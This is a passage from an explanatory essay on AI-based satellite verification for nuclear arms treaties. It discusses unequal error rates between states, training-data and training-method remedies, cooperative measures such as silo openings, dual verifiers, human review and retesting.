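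### Can a demand for equality lead to a better verifier?

Hardt and colleagues defend requiring equal error rates partly because it gives the decision maker an incentive to collect better data. The requirement shifts the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

The argument works well for false alarms. Suppose State A built the verifier and the treaty keeps State B's threshold at 2.5 until the model improves. State A then misses half of State B's violations, which gives it a strong reason to collect better data on State B's compliant sites. But if the parties also cut detection in State A to 50%, State B is worse off, because it relies on the verifier to catch State A's violations. State A may even welcome the change. A demand for equality therefore helps only if meeting it hurts the party that can improve the verifier.

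Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that measuring inequality gives a useful warning that a system may be harming some groups. They also accept leveling down as a temporary tactic, citing Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing any marriage licenses until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. State B could similarly insist that alarms count against neither side until the developers reduce the gap. This would put pressure on State A, but both states would be without the verifier in the meantime.

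### Better data

The parties should check whether a better model is available before they accept a worse error rate for any state. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether a different algorithm could reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. If one could, the parties would have little reason to keep the old verifier.

Adding images alone may not help much. *Delineate Anything v2* (2026) describes a model that outlines farm fields, tested in 100 countries. Expanding the training set from 22 million to 73 million examples raised the model's score by 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cleaning up the data, including inconsistent labels, added another 0.198. For a treaty verifier, State B's records of what was happening at a few hundred sites might therefore be more useful than a huge archive of images without such records.

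A developer with few reliable labels can first train on labels generated by software. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that this raised one detector's score by about 0.30 with only 50 hand-labeled images. The gain fell to about 0.15 with 300 images and almost disappeared with 443. Developers of a launcher detector would probably have closer to 50 examples than 443, but automatic labels for launchers may be much less reliable than those for schools.

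Training data from other countries helps with some features but not others. *AI-Derived Structural Building Intelligence for Urban Resilience* (2025) tested models that classify roofs in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Adding data from Saint Lucia and Dominica raised the best F1 score for roof pitch from 0.858 to 0.878 but slightly lowered the best score for roof material, from 0.835 to 0.827, probably because the mix of materials differs between the islands. By analogy, developers could pool images of missile silos, which look fairly similar everywhere, but might need a separate dataset for each country's shelters and garrisons.

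The state itself is the best source of such a dataset, but it could use the data to deceive the verifier. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada Iturria, Martindale et al., 2024) lists AI-generated fake information among the risks for safeguards. A state could also mislead the verifier with genuine images. If it supplied hundreds of images of one kind of shelter, all labeled harmless, the verifier might learn to ignore that kind, and the state could hide a violation in one. The rival should therefore photograph a random sample of the same sites itself and ask for evidence of what was inside.

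Artificial images can fill some of the remaining gaps, but Hoster and colleagues warned that such images tend to reflect their makers' preconceptions. *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025) describes a method that could reduce this problem for ordinary buildings. It starts from public maps of real roads and building outlines, then uses physics-based rendering to produce satellite images typical of the area. A developer could do the same for State B's bases if reliable maps of them existed.

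### Training that targets the worst-served group

Developers can also change how a model learns from the data they already have. One method, GroupDRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. On the Functional Map of the World benchmark, Crasto and Rolf found that it raised accuracy in the worst region from 47.6% to 50.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 67.1% to 65.0%. On two of their other three datasets, the worst group's score fell slightly.

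Their own method, which tells the model where each image was taken, did better on that benchmark, but it could be controversial in a treaty. If most known violations in the training set came from State B, the verifier might learn to treat State B's territory itself as suspicious.

*FairRSFM* compared GroupDRO and two other remedies on three Earth-observation models. For one model, GroupDRO raised the worst biome's score on a land-cover task from 74.5 to 89.7, while the overall score fell from 93.9 to 91.3. The gain may be unreliable because the smallest group in that test had only 25 images. Another remedy removes information about the biome from the features a model extracts. It raised both the overall and the worst-group scores for one model on one dataset but lowered both for the same model on another, possibly because the biome helps to identify the land cover. No remedy was best in every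 case, so a treaty should set the error rates a verifier must achieve and leave the choice of training method to its developers.

### Making the harder state easier to observe

No training method can enable an AI verifier to see behind a closed door. Morić and Korda propose that the monitoring state choose which missile silos it wants to see and give the host a time window to open them for a satellite. The treaty would limit the number of openings per year. The host could paint the missile's covering a distinctive color, light the inside of the silo or put radar reflectors in empty silos. Submarines in port would open their missile hatches in the same way.

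The benefit depends on the satellite's resolution. Morić and Korda don't know whether commercial images are sharp enough to show reliably if an open silo holds a missile. In one commercial picture of a submarine's open tubes, the five visible bumps could be missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites that resolve 10 centimeters could probably settle the question in good weather, unless the host used convincing decoys.

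For mobile launchers, the host would paint a code on each vehicle and expose it to satellites continuously, at agreed times or during surprise checks. If a code would reveal too much, all the launchers at one base could carry the same simple marking. The rival could then count them without tracking individual vehicles, and crews could cover or remove the marking before going on patrol.

In the earlier example of a state that hid 40% of its violations in closed shelters, the verifier missed 48.6% of all violations. If regular exposure reduced the hidden share to 10%, the miss rate would be

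0.1 × 97.7% + 0.9 × 15.9% ≈ 24.1%

Even occasional openings can be effective if the rival chooses which shelters to open. Suppose a state has declared 40 shelters empty but keeps illegal launchers in 4 of them. If the rival picks 10 shelters at random, it has a 70% chance of choosing at least one of the 4. The state must then open the chosen shelters before it has time to drive the launchers away.

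Codes are less useful against a state that leaves its illegal launchers unmarked. They help the verifier recognize declared launchers, which should reduce false alarms, but the verifier still has to recognize unmarked launchers by their shape.

Other measures would make it easier to detect activity at warhead stores. The host could cover access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that passing trucks leave traces that radar can detect. It could also obstruct the gates with concrete blocks that only heavy equipment could move. Sand would give the radar a similar surface in both states, though not under snow. Morić and Korda propose advance notice of missile loading. They cite an estimate that loading a large Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more than once every 12 hours to catch an unannounced loading.

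None of these measures requires inspectors on the ground, but they burden some states more than others. Morić and Korda acknowledge that restricting traffic at warhead stores would affect Russia more, because it has more of them. Exposing mobile launchers of intercontinental missiles would affect Russia and China but not the United States. A state that accepts these measures lowers its rival's risk of missing a violation, so it can fairly ask for something in return. One possibility is a higher alarm threshold, which would be less risky for the rival once it could see more.

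### Two verifiers

Each side could also run its own verifier. Suppose that State A's system has the error rates in the score model and State B's system is its mirror image, with a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 15.9% at home and 6.7% and 30.9% in State A. Each state then faces one system that works well on its territory and one that works badly. If the two systems make their errors independently, the combined rates are the same for both states:

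| Rule | False alarm rate in each state | Miss rate in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either system flags the case | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Alarm only if both systems flag it | 0.15% | 41.8% |

Unlike leveling down, this makes the error rates equal without deliberately making either system worse. A graduated response would use both rules. If only one system flags a case, the parties examine it more closely by satellite, and if both do, the rival formally requests an explanation. In 10,000 checks of either state with 10 real violations, both systems would flag about 15 compliant cases and 6 violations. Only one system would flag roughly 865 compliant cases and 4 violations, and both would miss less than one violation.

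Real systems would do worse, because snow and closed doors would cause errors in both. The two systems' errors are also unlikely to mirror each other exactly. A state with little AI expertise might have to rely on an ally's system, and military developers often collect more pictures of foreign equipment than of their own. Each government would also be tempted to adjust its system. If an accusation required both systems to agree, State B could block accusations against itself by making its verifier ignore everything on its own territory. The parties would therefore have to set fixed thresholds for both systems and test them on the same cases.

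The parties also need a way to settle disagreements, and Morić and Korda recommend a body like New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the parties could discuss technical questions and resolve disputes. Under New START, for example, Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers that the United States placed over the warheads of its Trident missiles, because they were concerned that a missile could carry more than eight warheads.

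### Human review and the right to contest an alarm

A verifier can also pass doubtful cases to people instead of deciding them itself. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a related idea on satellite images from several regions. The software gives a set of possible answers, rather than just one, that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. When calibrated on one region, the sets met this target overall but fell short in the worst region, while sets calibrated jointly across regions met it in every region.

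A treaty verifier could answer "alarm", "no alarm" or "unclear". In State B, it could raise an alarm above a score of 2.5, clear a case below 1.5 and send everything in between to analysts. The software would then wrongly flag 2.3% of compliant cases and wrongly clear 15.9% of violations, the same rates as in State A. But analysts would have to review about 1,360 of State B's 9,990 compliant cases. They might do that within an hour if the images were clear, judging by how quickly analysts checked candidates in the search for Chinese missile sites. More time would not help them interpret a picture of a closed shelter.

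If reviewers do not dismiss an alarm, the monitored state should have a right to reply before anyone calls the case a violation. The rival would have to share the image and say what it appears to show. Commercial images make this easier because, as Morić and Korda note, governments can share them without revealing what their own satellites can do. The monitored state could answer with maintenance records or by exposing the site to the next satellite. Morić and Korda see a state's ability to quickly demonstrate its willingness to comply as an advantage of satellite monitoring.

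The time limit for a reply should be set carefully, because a state that has a month to answer can also use that month to remove the evidence. The rival should therefore be able to request new images immediately, while the appeal continues.

Successful appeals would also produce reliable new training examples of harmless sites in State B. But no state would appeal to report a violation that the verifier missed, so training on appeals alone would reduce false alarms and might increase misses.

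### Testing after every update

A remedy may stop working when the data change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods for raising accuracy on the worst-served group in Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures. One method did slightly better than the paper's own on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the mix of species within the smallest group. For a treaty verifier, a comparable change might be a new type of launcher, which could lower accuracy even if the software stayed the same.

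The parties should repeat the test after every software update and whenever a state introduces important new equipment or buildings. The old version could stay in use until the new one passes. They should also run both versions on the same cases, because an update that lowers the average error rate may still add errors in one state. Each full test needs hundreds of compliant cases and dozens of staged violations, so a few large updates would be more practical than constant small ones.

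### Should states automate verification at all?

Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists raises the more basic objection that wanting to automate verification already presumes bad faith. If she is right, equal error rates would not remove the problem, because the distrust comes before the software and may outlast any improvement to it.

New START's inspections, like all verification, allowed for the possibility of cheating, but inspectors also met their hosts regularly and could ask about what they saw. A system that monitors every base on every satellite pass offers no such contact and can produce hundreds of suspicions that nobody would otherwise have had.

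Korda defends remote monitoring as a second-best plan. He and Morić would prefer a treaty with inspectors but consider one unrealistic for now, and the alternative to remote monitoring is no agreed verification. They hope a remote system would rebuild enough trust for inspections to resume, and automated monitoring would then reduce the number of visits needed. Even if relations got worse, each side would know more about the other's forces and have less reason to plan for the worst case.

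His case is convincing as long as the software supplements dealings between governments rather than replacing them. The proposal keeps data exchanges, notifications and a forum for disputes, and its cooperative measures depend on the monitored state's help. Morić and Korda expect consistent marking of launchers to signal an intention to cooperate. A large gap in error rates would undermine that signal, because a state that marked its launchers and opened its silos could still receive three times as many false alarms as its rival.
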